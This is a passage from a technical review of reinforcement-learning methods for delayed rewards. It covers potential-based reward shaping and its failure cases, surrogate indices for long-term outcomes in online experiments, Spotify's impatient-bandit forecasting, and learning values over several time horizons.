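The telescoping sum leaves a final term, γᵀΦ(s_T), and the guarantee holds only if the learner can't influence it. Marek Grześ showed in 2017 that a non-zero potential in a terminal state, where the episode ends, can change what the learner converges to. Suppose the corridor has a pit next to state 0 that ends the episode without a reward. In a straight line, the pit is as close to the goal as state 2, so the designer gives it the same potential, 1. Jumping into the pit then earns 0.9 × 1 − 0.81 = 0.09, while walking to the goal earns 0, so the best policy is to jump. If the pit's potential is zero instead, jumping earns −0.81.

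Training programs often stop an episode after a fixed number of steps, which causes a related problem. Müller and Kudenko set the potential to zero at these cut-offs as well. In one of their grid experiments, the other potentials were large negative numbers, so the return to zero produced a large reward wherever the episode stopped. In some runs, the agent got stuck moving in and out of a square where an earlier episode had been stopped.

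Designers may also want to improve the potential during training. Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko extended the theorem to this case in 2012, with the shaping reward

F = γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s)

The learner receives credit for the new state's potential at the moment it arrives and loses that same amount when it leaves. The terms still cancel, although shaping is no longer equivalent to a choice of starting values. Bahrpeyma adds that if the potential depends on the learner's own changing estimates, the guarantee applies to a larger problem whose states include those estimates, and doesn't automatically carry over to the original task.

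### Turning advice into potentials

It is often easier to say which action is good than to give every state a number. For example, an adviser might tell a learner in a grid to move right or down. In 2003, Wiewiora and two colleagues let the potential depend on the action as well as the state. The optimal action values under shaping are then Q*(s, a) − Φ(s, a). Because Φ(s, a) can differ between actions, subtracting it can change which action has the highest value, so the learner must add it back before choosing.

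Anna Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a more ambitious method in 2015, which was meant to convert any advice into a safe shaping reward. Let A(s, a) be the reward an adviser would like to give. The method trains a second value function, Φ, on the negative of this reward, so that it approaches

Φ(s, a) = −A(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′)

Rearranging gives γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = A(s, a), so the learner receives the adviser's reward as a difference in potentials. Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that if Φ started at zero, the learner could choose the action with the highest shaped value.

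*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020), which Harutyunyan co-authored, identified the error. The shaped action values differ from the true ones by the current potential Φₜ(s, a), not the initial potential Φ₀(s, a), so starting Φ at zero protects only the first decision. The method also couldn't have worked because, by the formula above, once Φ has settled the learner is training on the true reward plus the adviser's reward, as in the bicycle example.

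Behboudian and colleagues confirmed this in a grid of four squares, with an adviser who rewarded moves away from the goal. The 2015 method never learned the best route, even with more exploration. When they corrected it by adding Φₜ back before each choice, the learner found the best route despite the bad advice. But with good advice, the corrected learner was slower than one with no advice at all. Φ becomes more negative as good advice accumulates, so the correction subtracts more than the earlier shaping rewards had added. This discourages the actions that the adviser recommends.

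Their alternative doesn't change the reward. The learner estimates the true action values as usual and learns Φ separately. It chooses the action that maximises Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a), where the weight ξ starts at 1 and falls to zero during training, so the advice affects only early behaviour. In the small grid, this learner recovered from bad advice. With good advice, it learned faster than an unadvised learner in a 20-by-20 grid and in a task where a cart balances a pole. However, the researchers tuned how fast ξ falls, and in the small grid the best speed for bad advice was ten times the best speed for good advice. Someone who doesn't know how good the advice is can't choose the right speed in advance.

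### Bonuses for exploring

Some bonuses fit the theorem badly because they depend on the learner's whole history. A common example is a novelty bonus, which is high for unfamiliar situations and shrinks as the learner gets used to them. It can lead a learner to prefer novelty to the task. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested several ways to make such a bonus safe in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a learner without help rarely finds any reward.

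An earlier method by some of the same researchers adds the bonuses as they arise and subtracts them all at the end of the episode. Because of discounting, the final deduction has to be much larger than the bonuses. With γ = 0.99 and an episode of 1,000 steps, a bonus from the first step requires a deduction about 23,000 times its size. Each of the method's two versions was run once, and the learner never scored a point in either run. Deducting each bonus one step later worked better, but not as well as leaving the novelty bonus uncorrected. The fading-advice method of Behboudian and colleagues, adapted to this bonus, did well at first, but its scores fell as the bonus approached zero halfway through training and never recovered.

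The new method, called ADOPS, corrects a bonus only when the bonus would reverse a judgement based on the true reward. The learner keeps separate estimates for the true reward and the bonus. Suppose its current policy is worth 5 in true reward and 2 in bonuses, or 7 in total. An action worth 4 in true reward and 4 in bonuses has a total of 8, so the bonus would make a worse action look better than the current policy. ADOPS reduces the bonus until the total is just below 7. If another action is worth 6 in true reward but only 0.5 in bonuses, ADOPS raises its bonus by 0.5, which brings the total up to 7.

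These corrected rewards don't have to be differences in potentials, and the method doesn't need episodes that end. The proof assumes that training never settles on a policy that changing one action in one state would clearly improve. It also depends on accurate value estimates, which a learner doesn't have early on, so Forbes and colleagues tried a version that phases in the correction. Over 20 runs, that version scored highest and beat the uncorrected novelty bonus by a statistically significant margin (p = 0.038). This result is encouraging, but it covers only one game and one kind of bonus.

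### Replay buffers, normalisation and scale

The original theorem is about the task and doesn't cover how the learner is trained. Deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks to estimate values or choose actions, adds several complications.

Many of these systems keep old steps in a replay buffer and train on them again later. If the potential has changed since a step was stored, the shaping reward depends on which version the program uses. Suppose the potential of every state has risen from 1 to 2, and γ = 0.9. The old potentials give every stored step a shaping reward of 0.9 × 1 − 1 = −0.1, and the new ones give 0.9 × 2 − 2 = −0.2. But if the program uses the new potential only for the state the learner entered, the reward becomes 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8, and the learner gets a bonus for moving to any state.

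Bahrpeyma explains that the two consistent choices also have drawbacks. Keeping the original rewards preserves the cancellation along each original path, but a training batch then mixes steps from many versions of the potential. Recomputing everything gives a valid shaping reward each time, but the learner must solve a slightly different problem after every update. Bahrpeyma found no controlled study of which drawback matters more in practice.

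Reward normalisation, which rescales rewards to a standard range during training, can also interfere with the guarantee that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. Bahrpeyma warns that normalising the combined reward can change the weight of the shaping reward relative to the task reward. Dividing every reward by the same fixed number is harmless, but the divisor often changes during training. A learner might gain 1 for a step forward while the divisor is 1, then lose only 0.5 for the step back once the divisor has grown to 2, leaving a net gain of 0.5 for returning to where it started.

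The size of the potential also affects learning, even though the theorem allows any size. Suppose state 2 in the corridor has a potential of 5. Entering the goal then earns 1 − 5 = −4. Finishing is still the best policy, because never finishing earns −5 in the long run. But a learner whose estimates start at zero receives a large penalty at the goal and avoids it until it learns that everything else is worse. Müller and Kudenko derive limits that prevent this. If the reward is 1 at the goal and 0 at other steps, and the estimates start at zero, all potentials should be between 0 and 1.

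Müller and Kudenko also show that adding a constant c to every non-terminal potential can greatly affect learning. It changes the reward for each ordinary step by −(1 − γ)c. In a task that never ends, this doesn't change which policy is best, but it does change which early steps look better than the learner's initial estimates. Müller and Kudenko choose c so that a step with no progress looks neutral. They tested this in a grid with a reward only at the goal, using initial estimates of −1, 0 and 1. For each estimate, only the constant chosen to match it led to the best route within 250,000 steps.

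The results with neural networks were less uniform. In Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to build up speed to climb a hill, the learner loses 1 per step. A shift that cancelled this loss gave the best results, and only the unshifted potential also solved the task reliably. In the pole-balancing task, the learner gains 1 per step. Any shift that raised the step reward led to almost complete failure, while zero or negative shifts all helped, and their size made little difference.

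Discounting can also make the shaping reward negative when the learner is making progress. With γ = 0.99 and a current potential of 0.9, this happens when a step raises the potential by less than about 0.009. Müller and Kudenko reduce this effect by making the potential grow exponentially, so that the same small step produces a larger change.

### Learning the potential from pretrained models

Writing a good potential by hand takes time and knowledge of the task, so researchers have recently tried to get one from models that already contain some knowledge of the world. Because of the theorem, these models don't have to be very accurate, since mistakes in a potential should only slow learning. Mistakes can change the goal when a model's judgements are used directly as rewards.

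Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, give a vision-language model a short description of the task and two pictures of a robot arm, and ask which picture is closer to the goal. A second network learns a score from many such comparisons. The researchers map the score to the range from 0 to 0.9, so that it stays below the goal reward of 1, and use it as the potential.

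They tested the method on simulated tasks such as pressing a button, opening a window and turning on a light, with five training runs per method. On all the tasks, it learned faster than training with the true reward alone. On the button task, it also beat a detailed, hand-designed reward. A comparison method that added the score directly to the true reward did about as well on two tasks, but on three others it interfered with learning and could settle on worse policies.

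The model's judgements were often poor. Their accuracy ranged from 48% to 75%, compared with 49.5% for always picking the same side, and was only 59% on the button task. On two tasks where the model was no more accurate than chance, the shaped learner still slightly outperformed one trained on the true reward alone.

Müller and Kudenko then replaced the model with artificial labels of known accuracy. Learning was faster than with random labels once accuracy reached about 60%. When every label was wrong, the learner started slowly but still learned the task, as the theorem predicts. Surprisingly, it eventually outperformed the learner without shaping. Müller and Kudenko suggest that even wrong potentials may encourage useful exploration. If so, some of the method's benefit doesn't come from the model's knowledge of the task.

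There is also some doubt about the guarantee itself. The program recomputes the shaping rewards in its replay buffer whenever the potential changes, and Müller and Kudenko justify this with Devlin and Kudenko's theorem for changing potentials. Bahrpeyma objects that the published description doesn't make clear whether both potentials in each stored step are updated. If only one is, the cancellation fails, and if both are, that theorem still isn't the one that applies.

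Language-model agents need similar help on long tasks. In *World Potential Model*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested how well existing models judge progress in two text-based environments, ALFWorld (household tasks) and ScienceWorld (simple science experiments). Given two partly completed attempts, the models identified the more advanced one 92.5% of the time on average. To turn these judgements into numbers, the researchers listed milestones for each task, based on its description and one successful example. The models placed an attempt at the right milestone about 75% of the time.

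Zhao and colleagues then used changes in this potential to train three small language models. They compared this method with GRPO, which samples several attempts at the same task and scores each one against the group average. Their version of GRPO used only the final result, so every action in an attempt got the same credit. Training with the potential raised the success rate in all six comparisons, by between 3.1 and 8.3 percentage points (the largest gain was from 66.4% to 74.7%). Since the new method also gave each step its own credit, the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the quality of the progress judgements.

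By design, this method does not guarantee that the best policy stays unchanged, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. It calculates each change in potential with the discount factor γ, but adds up the changes with a smaller factor, γρ, where ρ is between 0 and 1. The potentials in the middle of an attempt therefore don't cancel, and early progress counts for more.

Even with ρ = 1, their formula keeps the potential of the final state instead of setting it to zero. Without discounting, an attempt that starts at a potential of 0, reaches 0.8 and then fails keeps a credit of 0.8, while a successful attempt earns 2. A policy that always reaches 0.8 and never finishes therefore scores 0.8, which is more than the 0.6 scored by a policy that succeeds in 30% of its attempts and makes no progress in the others.

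## The case for predicting delayed rewards from early signals

Potential-based shaping is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged, however badly a fast signal predicts the true reward. But designers often have records showing how well the signal predicts, and the guarantee does not take them into account. Spotify, for example, has both the second-day visits and the 60-day totals for podcasts released last year, so it can estimate a new podcast's 60-day total from its second-day visits. This approach treats a fast signal as evidence about the true reward, which should change the learner's estimate only as much as its predictive accuracy justifies.

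### How far the estimate should move

Suppose that listeners to a typical new show listen on 10 of the first 60 days, and that this figure varies between shows with a standard deviation of 4 days. An early signal, such as the share of listeners who return on the second day, has a correlation of 0.6 with the long-run figure. For one new show, the signal comes in one standard deviation above average. If both quantities follow bell curves, the best estimate of the show's long-run listening is

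10 + 0.6 × 4 × 1 = 12.4 days

and the standard deviation that remains is

4 × √(1 − 0.6²) = 3.2 days

Taking the signal at face value means assuming that a show one standard deviation above average on the second day will also be one standard deviation above average after 60 days. That gives an estimate of 14 days, which over-credits the show by 1.6 days. The error grows with the signal. For a show two standard deviations above average, the estimate should be 14.8 days, but taking the signal at face value gives 18. A recommender that ranks shows by their early signals therefore makes its largest overestimates for the shows it promotes most.

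The signal also leaves a lot of uncertainty, since it reduces the standard deviation by only a fifth. A sensible system would give this show more listeners to find out how good it is before deciding whether to commit to it.

### Surrogates and the surrogate index

A correlation between an early signal and a later reward doesn't show what will happen to the reward if someone acts to raise the signal. Medical researchers met this problem early, because a drug trial may measure cholesterol when the real concern is heart disease years later. In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a condition for using such a substitute, or surrogate. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (Yang, Eckles and colleagues, 2020) explains that the treatment and the outcome must be independent once the surrogate is known. If we know a patient's cholesterol level, also knowing whether the patient took the drug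 shouldn't improve our prediction of heart disease. The easiest way to meet the condition is for the drug to affect heart disease only through cholesterol.

A single measurement rarely captures the whole effect. In 2019, the economist Susan Athey and colleagues developed a way to combine many early measurements into one prediction, which they called a surrogate index. It needs two sets of data. The experiment supplies each person's treatment A, background characteristics X and early measurements S, but the outcome Y hasn't arrived yet. Older records supply X, S and Y. The analyst uses the older records to fit

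Ỹ = E[Y | S, X]

which is the average outcome for people with given early measurements and characteristics. The analyst then calculates Ỹ for everyone in the experiment. In a simple randomised experiment, the estimated long-term effect is the average of Ỹ in the treated group minus its average in the untreated group. This gives the true average effect under three assumptions:

- Among people with the same X, chance alone decides who gets which treatment, and everyone could have received any of them. A randomised experiment ensures this.
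- Surrogacy: among people with the same S and X, the treatment carries no further information about Y.
- Comparability: people with the same S and X have the same distribution of outcomes in the experiment as in the older records.

In the earlier podcast example, listeners who came back on the second day listened on 20 of the first 60 days, and the others on 5. Suppose a new home page raises the share who come back from 20% to 30%. The average index rises from 8 days to 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 5 = 9.5, an estimated gain of 1.5 days. But if the page raises that share by sending a reminder on the second day, the extra visitors might tap the reminder, lose interest, and listen on only 5 days, like those who don't come back. The true gain would then be zero, because visits prompted by a reminder don't predict later listening the way visits in the older records did.

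Surrogacy and comparability are strong assumptions, and analysts can't fully test them without the long-term outcome. Yang and colleagues point out that choosing between actions requires weaker assumptions. If the new page really adds 0.3 days and the index predicts 1.5, the company still makes the right choice. The index causes a loss only when it gets the sign of an effect wrong, which is most likely when the true effect is small.

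### The surrogate paradox

Sometimes a treatment improves the early measure but worsens the outcome, which researchers call the surrogate paradox. In the best-known case, doctors in the 1980s often gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because survivors with many irregular beats were more likely to die suddenly. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this practice by enrolling only patients whose irregular beats the drugs had already suppressed and randomly assigning them to a drug or a placebo. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo. The drugs seem to have caused fatal heart rhythms, an effect that the count of irregular beats didn't include.

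The paradox can occur even if the treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogate. Bibaut, Kallus and Lal (2024), in *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices*, describe how this could happen at a streaming service. Suppose half the subscribers are loyal and will stay whatever happens, while the other half are close to cancelling. A new home page adds four hours of viewing a month for the loyal half and takes away one hour from the others. Average viewing rises by 1.5 hours, but cancellations also rise because the lost hour leads some of the less loyal subscribers to leave.

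Facebook switched off several quality filters, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports that these users were more active than others by most measures after one month, but less active after two years. If Facebook had stopped the experiment after a month, it would have concluded that its filters reduced activity.

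### Forecasting in two stages

An experiment needs one estimate, but a recommender has to keep making forecasts for new items while it waits for outcomes. Mann, Gowal and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from Delayed Outcomes via Proxies with Applications to Recommender Systems*, consider an online shop that wants to know whether customers will finish an ebook within 90 days. After one day, it can already see how far each customer has read. Their "factored forecaster" divides the prediction into two parts:

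p(y | x) = Σ g(y | z) h(z | x)

Here x is the book and customer, z is the early signal, y is the outcome, and the sum runs over all possible signals. The function h predicts how far someone will read on the first day, and the forecaster can update it daily. The function g predicts from that first day's reading whether they will finish. Its data take 90 days to arrive, but it is the same function for every book, so the shop can apply what it learned from older books to one released this morning.

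Mann and colleagues compare forecasters by their regret, which is their total prediction loss beyond that of the best possible forecaster. Let D be the delay, counted in predictions made before an outcome arrives, and N the number of different items. If a forecaster ignores the early signal, its regret can grow with D × N, because every new item can start another long wait. The factored forecaster's regret grows with D + N, because it waits to learn g only once. With D = 1,000 and N = 100, D × N is 100,000 and D + N is 1,100. These figures leave out logarithms and factors for the number of possible signals and outcomes.

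The advantage depends on the order in which items arrive. It is large when a popular new book attracts a burst of requests before anyone has had time to finish it. If items arrive at random from a fixed distribution, a learner that ignores the signal also has regret that grows with D + N.

The result assumes that the outcome depends on the book only through the signal, much like Prentice's condition. Reading 50 pages in a day would have to predict the same outcome for a novella as for a thousand-page history. The shop could include the book's length in the signal, but books would still differ in other ways. Mann and colleagues therefore built a second version that learns a correction for each item as the true outcomes come in.

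They tested both versions on GitHub, a website for software projects, by predicting whether a project would receive at least three updates within three weeks. The early signal was the number of updates in the first week. When the test switched from quiet projects to busy ones, both factored versions recovered about two and a half weeks sooner than a forecaster that did not use the signal. Both also did better than that forecaster on data from an online marketplace when new items kept appearing. When the mix of items changed slowly, the plain factored version did worse than the forecaster without the signal, while the corrected version did about as well as that forecaster. The correction therefore helped when the signal was incomplete and did little harm when the signal was good.

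### Choosing what to recommend while the results come in

Even with forecasts, a system must still decide which shows to try. It learns about a new show only by recommending it, and every recommendation of a poor show wastes a chance to recommend a good one. This is a bandit problem, named after slot machines, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and sees the result only for the one it picked. Regret is the reward lost by not always picking the best option.

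The "impatient bandit" algorithm that Zhang and colleagues developed for Spotify first uses records of older shows to estimate three things: the average share of listeners who are active on each of the 60 days, how those 60 figures vary and move together between shows (a table of covariances, Σ), and how much listeners to the same show differ from one another (a second table, V). If shows with a strong first week usually have a strong eighth week too, that correlation appears in Σ.

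A Bayesian filter then updates the forecast for each new show whenever more data arrive. In the form that McDonald, Maystre and colleagues (2023) gave in an earlier paper, also called *Impatient Bandits*, the update for one listener is

new forecast = old forecast + C (Σₒ + Vₒ)⁻¹ (observed − expected)

The forecast is a list of 60 daily figures whose sum is the expected reward. Σₒ and Vₒ are the parts of the tables for the days observed so far, and C contains the covariances between those days and all 60. With a single early signal, this is the same calculation that gave 12.4 days. When V is large, one listener barely changes the forecast, but the noise in the average of n listeners is only V/n. The filter also updates the uncertainty, which doesn't fall to zero however many people try the show in its first week, because the first week doesn't fully determine the eighth.

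The system chooses by Thompson sampling. For each listener, it draws a value for every show from that show's current probability distribution and recommends the show with the highest draw. Suppose an established show has an estimate of 13 days with a standard deviation of 0.5, and a new show has an estimate of 12.4 days with a standard deviation of 3.2. If these are the only two shows, the new one gets about 43% of the recommendations, although its estimate is lower. If further data bring its estimate to 11 days with a standard deviation of 1, its share drops to about 4%. The system thus explores more when estimates are uncertain, and it can drop a weak show weeks before any 60-day record is complete.

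Zhang and colleagues also prove a limit on the expected regret each day. It depends on what they call the value of progressive feedback, which is the amount of information that the partial records add about a show's average reward, beyond what the complete records already provide. With bell curves, this equals the logarithm of the standard deviation without the partial records divided by the standard deviation with them. In the opening example, the value is ln(4 / 3.2) ≈ 0.22. Apart from a small rounding term, the limit on regret is the limit for a learner that waits for complete records, multiplied by

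e^(−value)

which here is 0.8. Useless signals have a value of zero and leave the limit unchanged, while perfect ones make the delay irrelevant. The proof assumes that the outcomes follow bell curves and that the starting beliefs are correct. It also measures the information the system could have had if it had tried every show on every earlier listener, so the value describes how informative the early days are and doesn't depend on the algorithm.

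In simulations based on records of 200 podcasts, the impatient bandit algorithm had only slightly more regret than a hypothetical learner that saw all 60 days of results immediately. The regret of the learner that optimized for second-day visits kept growing. The learner that waited for full results did about as badly for the first 60 days and then improved. In a more realistic test, where a new show replaced an old one every day, waiting never helped, and the impatient bandit had less than half the regret of either alternative.

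Most of this success came from the records of older shows. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the learned starting beliefs with uninformative ones, the algorithm did about as badly as one that waits for the delayed rewards. A company with no history of similar products therefore can't expect the same benefit.

### The Spotify experiment

Spotify tested the filter in a two-month experiment involving hundreds of millions of users, on a row of its home page that suggests unfamiliar podcasts. The control group's system scored each show by multiplying the chance that the user would try it by the number of days they were then likely to listen. It estimated the number of days only from people who had discovered the show at least 60 days earlier, and gave newer shows a default value. The treatment group's system used the same formula, but its filter also learned from incomplete records.

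For recently released shows, the new system raised the number of people who tried a show per impression (one appearance of a recommendation on a user's screen) by nearly 30%. Days and minutes of listening per impression over the following 60 days both rose by more than 50%. The total number of recommendations for new shows barely changed, but more of them went to shows that later kept their listeners well. Across all podcasts in the row, days of listening per impression rose by 7% and minutes by over 10%, while slightly fewer people tried a show.

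The experiment is strong evidence for the forecasts because the researchers measured actual listening over 60 days. The tested system ranked shows by their estimated value and did no deliberate exploring, so the experiment isn't evidence for Thompson sampling. It also doesn't compare the filter with a system that optimizes for clicks, because the control waited for delayed rewards.

### How often surrogates lead to the right decision

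Netflix has checked surrogates against a much larger set of experiments. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) studied 1,098 test versions from 200 experiments on its personalisation algorithms. They used a simple linear model to predict the 63-day average of a daily measure from its values on the first 14 days. They then checked whether Netflix would have launched the same versions using these predictions as it would using the actual 63-day averages, assuming it launches versions with a statistically significant benefit.

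The decisions agreed about 95% of the time, largely because most versions didn't qualify for launch either way. Of the versions that the index would have launched, 79% qualified on day 63 (the index's precision). It would have launched 65% of all the versions that qualified on day 63 (its recall). These figures imply that only about one version in ten qualified on day 63, so a rule of never launching anything would have agreed about 90% of the time.

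The index may still be worth using despite the misses. With a recall of 65%, Netflix would need about 53% more experiments to get the same total benefit, but shortening each one from two months to two weeks could raise its capacity by up to 300%. None of the versions that Netflix would have launched based on the index did significant harm by day 63. However, the 63-day average includes the 14 days that the index uses, so some agreement between them is automatic. A reversal like Facebook's could also take longer than two months to appear.

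In 2018, *The Boston Globe* gave 806 of about 45,000 digital subscribers a discount, from $6.93 to $4.99 a week for eight weeks. Yang and colleagues built an index from each subscriber's revenue and reading over the next six months, and used it to work out who should get a discount. After 18 months, they compared the resulting policy with alternatives, using actual revenue.

The policy trained on the index earned significantly more than the status quo of giving nobody a discount. Policies trained directly on revenue from the first one to six months did not detectably beat the status quo. One likely reason is that a discount lowers revenue immediately, while its benefit comes later, from subscribers who would otherwise have left. An index based on only the first month also failed, because the discount was still running and nobody had yet reacted to the return of the full price.

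The index policy earned an estimated $8 less per subscriber than a policy trained on the true 18-month revenue (95% confidence interval from $24 less to $5 more). Sigerson and colleagues caution that this comparison had little statistical power, so it could have missed a sizeable loss. The main reported benefit, $4–5 million over three years across two experiments, is also a projection that relies on the index itself.

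Sigerson and colleagues based their review on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most experts thought that effects rarely change sign between the short and long run. They expected reversals mainly from changes to content quality, from pricing, and in games that push players hard to spend money. Changes in size are more common. Notification badges at Pinterest initially raised daily use by 7%, but the increase later shrank to 2.5%. At the music service Pandora, the effect of extra advertising was more than twice as large after a year as after two months.

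The experts also found elaborate indices hard to justify, because the early value of the long-term measure itself is often hard to beat and much easier to explain. For example, daily use in the first week can be used to predict daily use in six months. But their confidence about reversals rests partly on unpublished experience, and according to the review, systematic public evidence is scarce. Companies run few long experiments, and they tend to stop those with very good or very bad early results.

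### Hidden causes and noisy measurements

The hardest problem is that an unrecorded factor may affect both the early signal and the outcome. For example, people with more free time watch more this week and are also more likely to keep their subscriptions. An index fitted to observational data attributes the whole association to viewing, so it overestimates how much extra viewing would improve retention.

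In *The Proximal Surrogate Index*, Hung and Chen (2026) try to correct for hidden causes using two further measurements that indirectly reflect them. In a study of job training, for example, a test score from before the training may reflect ability, and a later survey may reflect motivation. Neither has to measure the hidden cause exactly. But the test score must have no direct link to the training or to early employment, and the survey must add nothing to the prediction of later earnings once early employment and the hidden cause are known.

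Hung and Chen tested the new method on data from a randomised trial of Job Corps, a training programme for disadvantaged young Americans. The trial found that the programme raised weekly earnings in the fourth year by $15.30. Hung and Chen hid fourth-year earnings for half the sample and tried to estimate the effect from earnings and employment in years two and three. The standard surrogate index gave $7.05, less than half the trial's estimate. The new method gave $16.43, with a standard error of $7.92. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about $1 to $32, which includes the standard index's estimate. Comparability was also easy to achieve in this test because both halves of the sample came from the same trial.

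Noise in the early measurements can cause a similar shortfall. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies* (Lal, Imbens and Hull, 2026) considers early measurements that all reflect one underlying state, such as a customer's satisfaction. If each has independent noise with the same variance as the state, an index built from one measurement recovers half of a treatment's true effect on average, while four recover 80% and nine recover 90%. Adding measurements therefore helps even if none is very good, provided their errors are independent.

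This shortfall comes from the same kind of shrinkage that turned 14 days into 12.4. The shrinkage is correct in a forecast about one customer, because a high reading may be luck. But a treatment effect is an average over thousands of people, so most of that luck has already cancelled out, and shrinking the effect makes it too small. The Spotify filter avoids this particular error by estimating the differences between shows separately from the differences between listeners.

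Bibaut and colleagues use past experiments to deal with hidden causes. They look for a function h of the early measurements whose average matches the average long-term outcome in every past treatment group:

E[Y − h(S) | A] = 0

People were assigned to groups at random, so those with free time should be about equally common in every group, and free time can't explain why the groups differ. This holds if free time adds to the outcome separately and doesn't change the effect of an hour of viewing. In small groups, chance can still put more heavy viewers in one group than another, which raises both the early and late figures for that group and makes the link between them look stronger than it is. The researchers correct for this by splitting every group in two and combining the errors from the two halves.

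The experts in the industry review preferred indices learned from experiments for the same reason, but few of their companies have enough long experiments to build one. A company that fits an index in the simplest way needs at least as many experiments as the index has components. The index may also fail for kinds of changes that the experiments didn't test. For example, if visits in the first week predicted long-term use in past tests, a team could raise those visits by sending a notification every seven days, and they would then no longer predict long-term use. An index learned from notification tests can also mislead a company about changes to its ranking algorithm, so the company needs at least some long ranking experiments to check the index before relying on it.

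## The case for learning values over several time horizons

Spotify's podcast forecasts cover a fixed period of 60 days. Many other learners collect rewards with no fixed end, so the designer has to decide how far ahead they should look. A longer horizon includes late consequences that a shorter one ignores, but it takes much more experience to learn. A learner can avoid choosing a single horizon by keeping several estimates of the same future reward, each over a different horizon, and using the ones that settle quickly to help learn the others.

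### The discount factor as a time-scale

The discount factor γ sets the horizon. The weights on successive rewards, 1, γ, γ², …, add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is a rough measure of how many steps ahead the learner takes into account. This is 10 steps with γ = 0.9 and 100 with γ = 0.99. The weights shrink gradually, so with γ = 0.9 a reward 10 steps away still keeps 35% of its value.

Short horizons introduce bias. Suppose a learner can take a reward of 1 now or a reward of 3 after 20 steps, and the designer wants the larger total. With γ = 0.9, the later reward is worth only 0.36, so the learner takes the 1. With γ = 0.99, it is worth 2.45, so the learner waits for the 3.

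Longer horizons make returns noisier, because each return sums more random rewards. If the reward at every step has independent noise with a variance of 1, the variance of the return is 1/(1 − γ²), which is about 5 for γ = 0.9 and 50 for γ = 0.99. The learner with the longer horizon therefore needs nearly ten times as many samples to estimate its expected return with the same precision.

A somewhat longer horizon isn't always better than a short one. In *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026) describe a fork where the left branch gives 10 immediately, and the right branch gives 0, then 50, then −50. Without discounting, the right branch's rewards sum to zero. A learner with γ below about 0.28 goes left because it gives the 50 little weight, and one with γ above about 0.72 goes left because it also gives weight to the loss. Between those values, the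 learner gives the gain enough weight but the loss too little, so it goes right.

### Building a long horizon from short ones

In 2019, Romoff, Henderson and colleagues, in *Separating value functions across time-scales*, proposed a way to learn a long-horizon value in pieces, called TD(Δ). The designer picks a series of increasing discounts γ₀, γ₁, …, γ_Z. Let V_z be the value function for discount γ_z. The first component is the value over the shortest horizon, and each later component is the difference that a longer horizon makes:

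W₀ = V₀, and W_z = V_z − V_z₋₁

Adding the components gives V₀ + (V₁ − V₀) + … + (V_Z − V_Z₋₁). Everything cancels except V_Z, the value over the longest horizon.

The learner can estimate each component without first learning the full value. For a fixed policy, the values at two neighbouring discounts satisfy

V_z(s) = E[r + γ_z V_z(s′)]

V_z₋₁(s) = E[r + γ_z₋₁ V_z₋₁(s′)]

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes the reward r. Replacing V_z(s′) with V_z₋₁(s′) + W_z(s′) then gives

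W_z(s) = E[(γ_z − γ_z₋₁) V_z₋₁(s′) + γ_z W_z(s′)]

This has the same form as an ordinary value equation, with the shorter-horizon value of the next state in place of the reward. The temporal-difference update is therefore

W_z(s) ← W_z(s) + η_z [(γ_z − γ_z₋₁) V_z₋₁(s′) + γ_z W_z(s′) − W_z(s)]

where η_z is the learning rate for that component. The first component uses the ordinary update with the real reward.

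In the corridor with states 0, 1 and 2, a learner that always steps right and uses discounts of 0.5 and 0.9 would end up with these values:

| State | W₀ (value with γ = 0.5) | W₁ | Sum (value with γ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

For state 0, the equation for W₁ gives 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.56, as it should. Most of the value of state 2 comes from the near future, so the short-horizon component accounts for all of it. State 0 is further from the goal, and the second component supplies most of its value.

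The benefit of splitting the value comes from treating its components differently. Romoff and colleagues prove that, for tables and other linear value functions, the sum of the components behaves exactly like a single ordinary estimate if the starting values match and every component uses the same learning rate and the same number of real rewards before relying on an estimate. A component with a horizon of 4 steps can instead use about 4 real rewards and then an estimate, while one with a horizon of 100 uses about 100. The short components then contain less noise, but any errors in them carry over to the long ones.

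*Composite Q-learning*, by Kalweit, Huegle and Boedecker (2019), uses the same idea with a cut-off in steps. One set of estimates covers the rewards in the next n steps and another everything after that, each with its own learning rate. Again, the method is equivalent to ordinary Q-learning if all the rates are equal. Kalweit et al. attribute the gain to the shortest-horizon predictions, which are the easiest and can settle first, giving the longer ones a more stable base.

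Romoff and colleagues tested TD(Δ) on a ring of five states, where they could calculate the true values. It was either about as accurate as a single estimate or significantly more accurate, and its advantage tended to grow with the horizon. They then added it to PPO and trained it ten times on each of nine difficult Atari games. In *Hero*, the average final score rose from about 21,000 to 29,000. A version of PPO with an equally large network reached 23,500, so the extra parameters explain only part of the gain. Performance also clearly improved in *Q\*bert* and *Ms. Pac-Man*.

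In *Zaxxon*, however, the score fell from about 7,400 to 400, or to 3,300 in a second version of the method. The score in *Wizard of Wor* also fell. These two games had the rarest rewards, about one per 100 steps, compared with 12 or 13 in the three games above. When rewards are that rare, a short-horizon component has little to learn from, and the longer components then build on estimates close to zero. Romoff and colleagues brought the scores back to the standard method's level by lengthening the shortest horizon. TD(Δ) therefore helps most when informative rewards already arrive often, whereas designers most need help when such rewards are rare.

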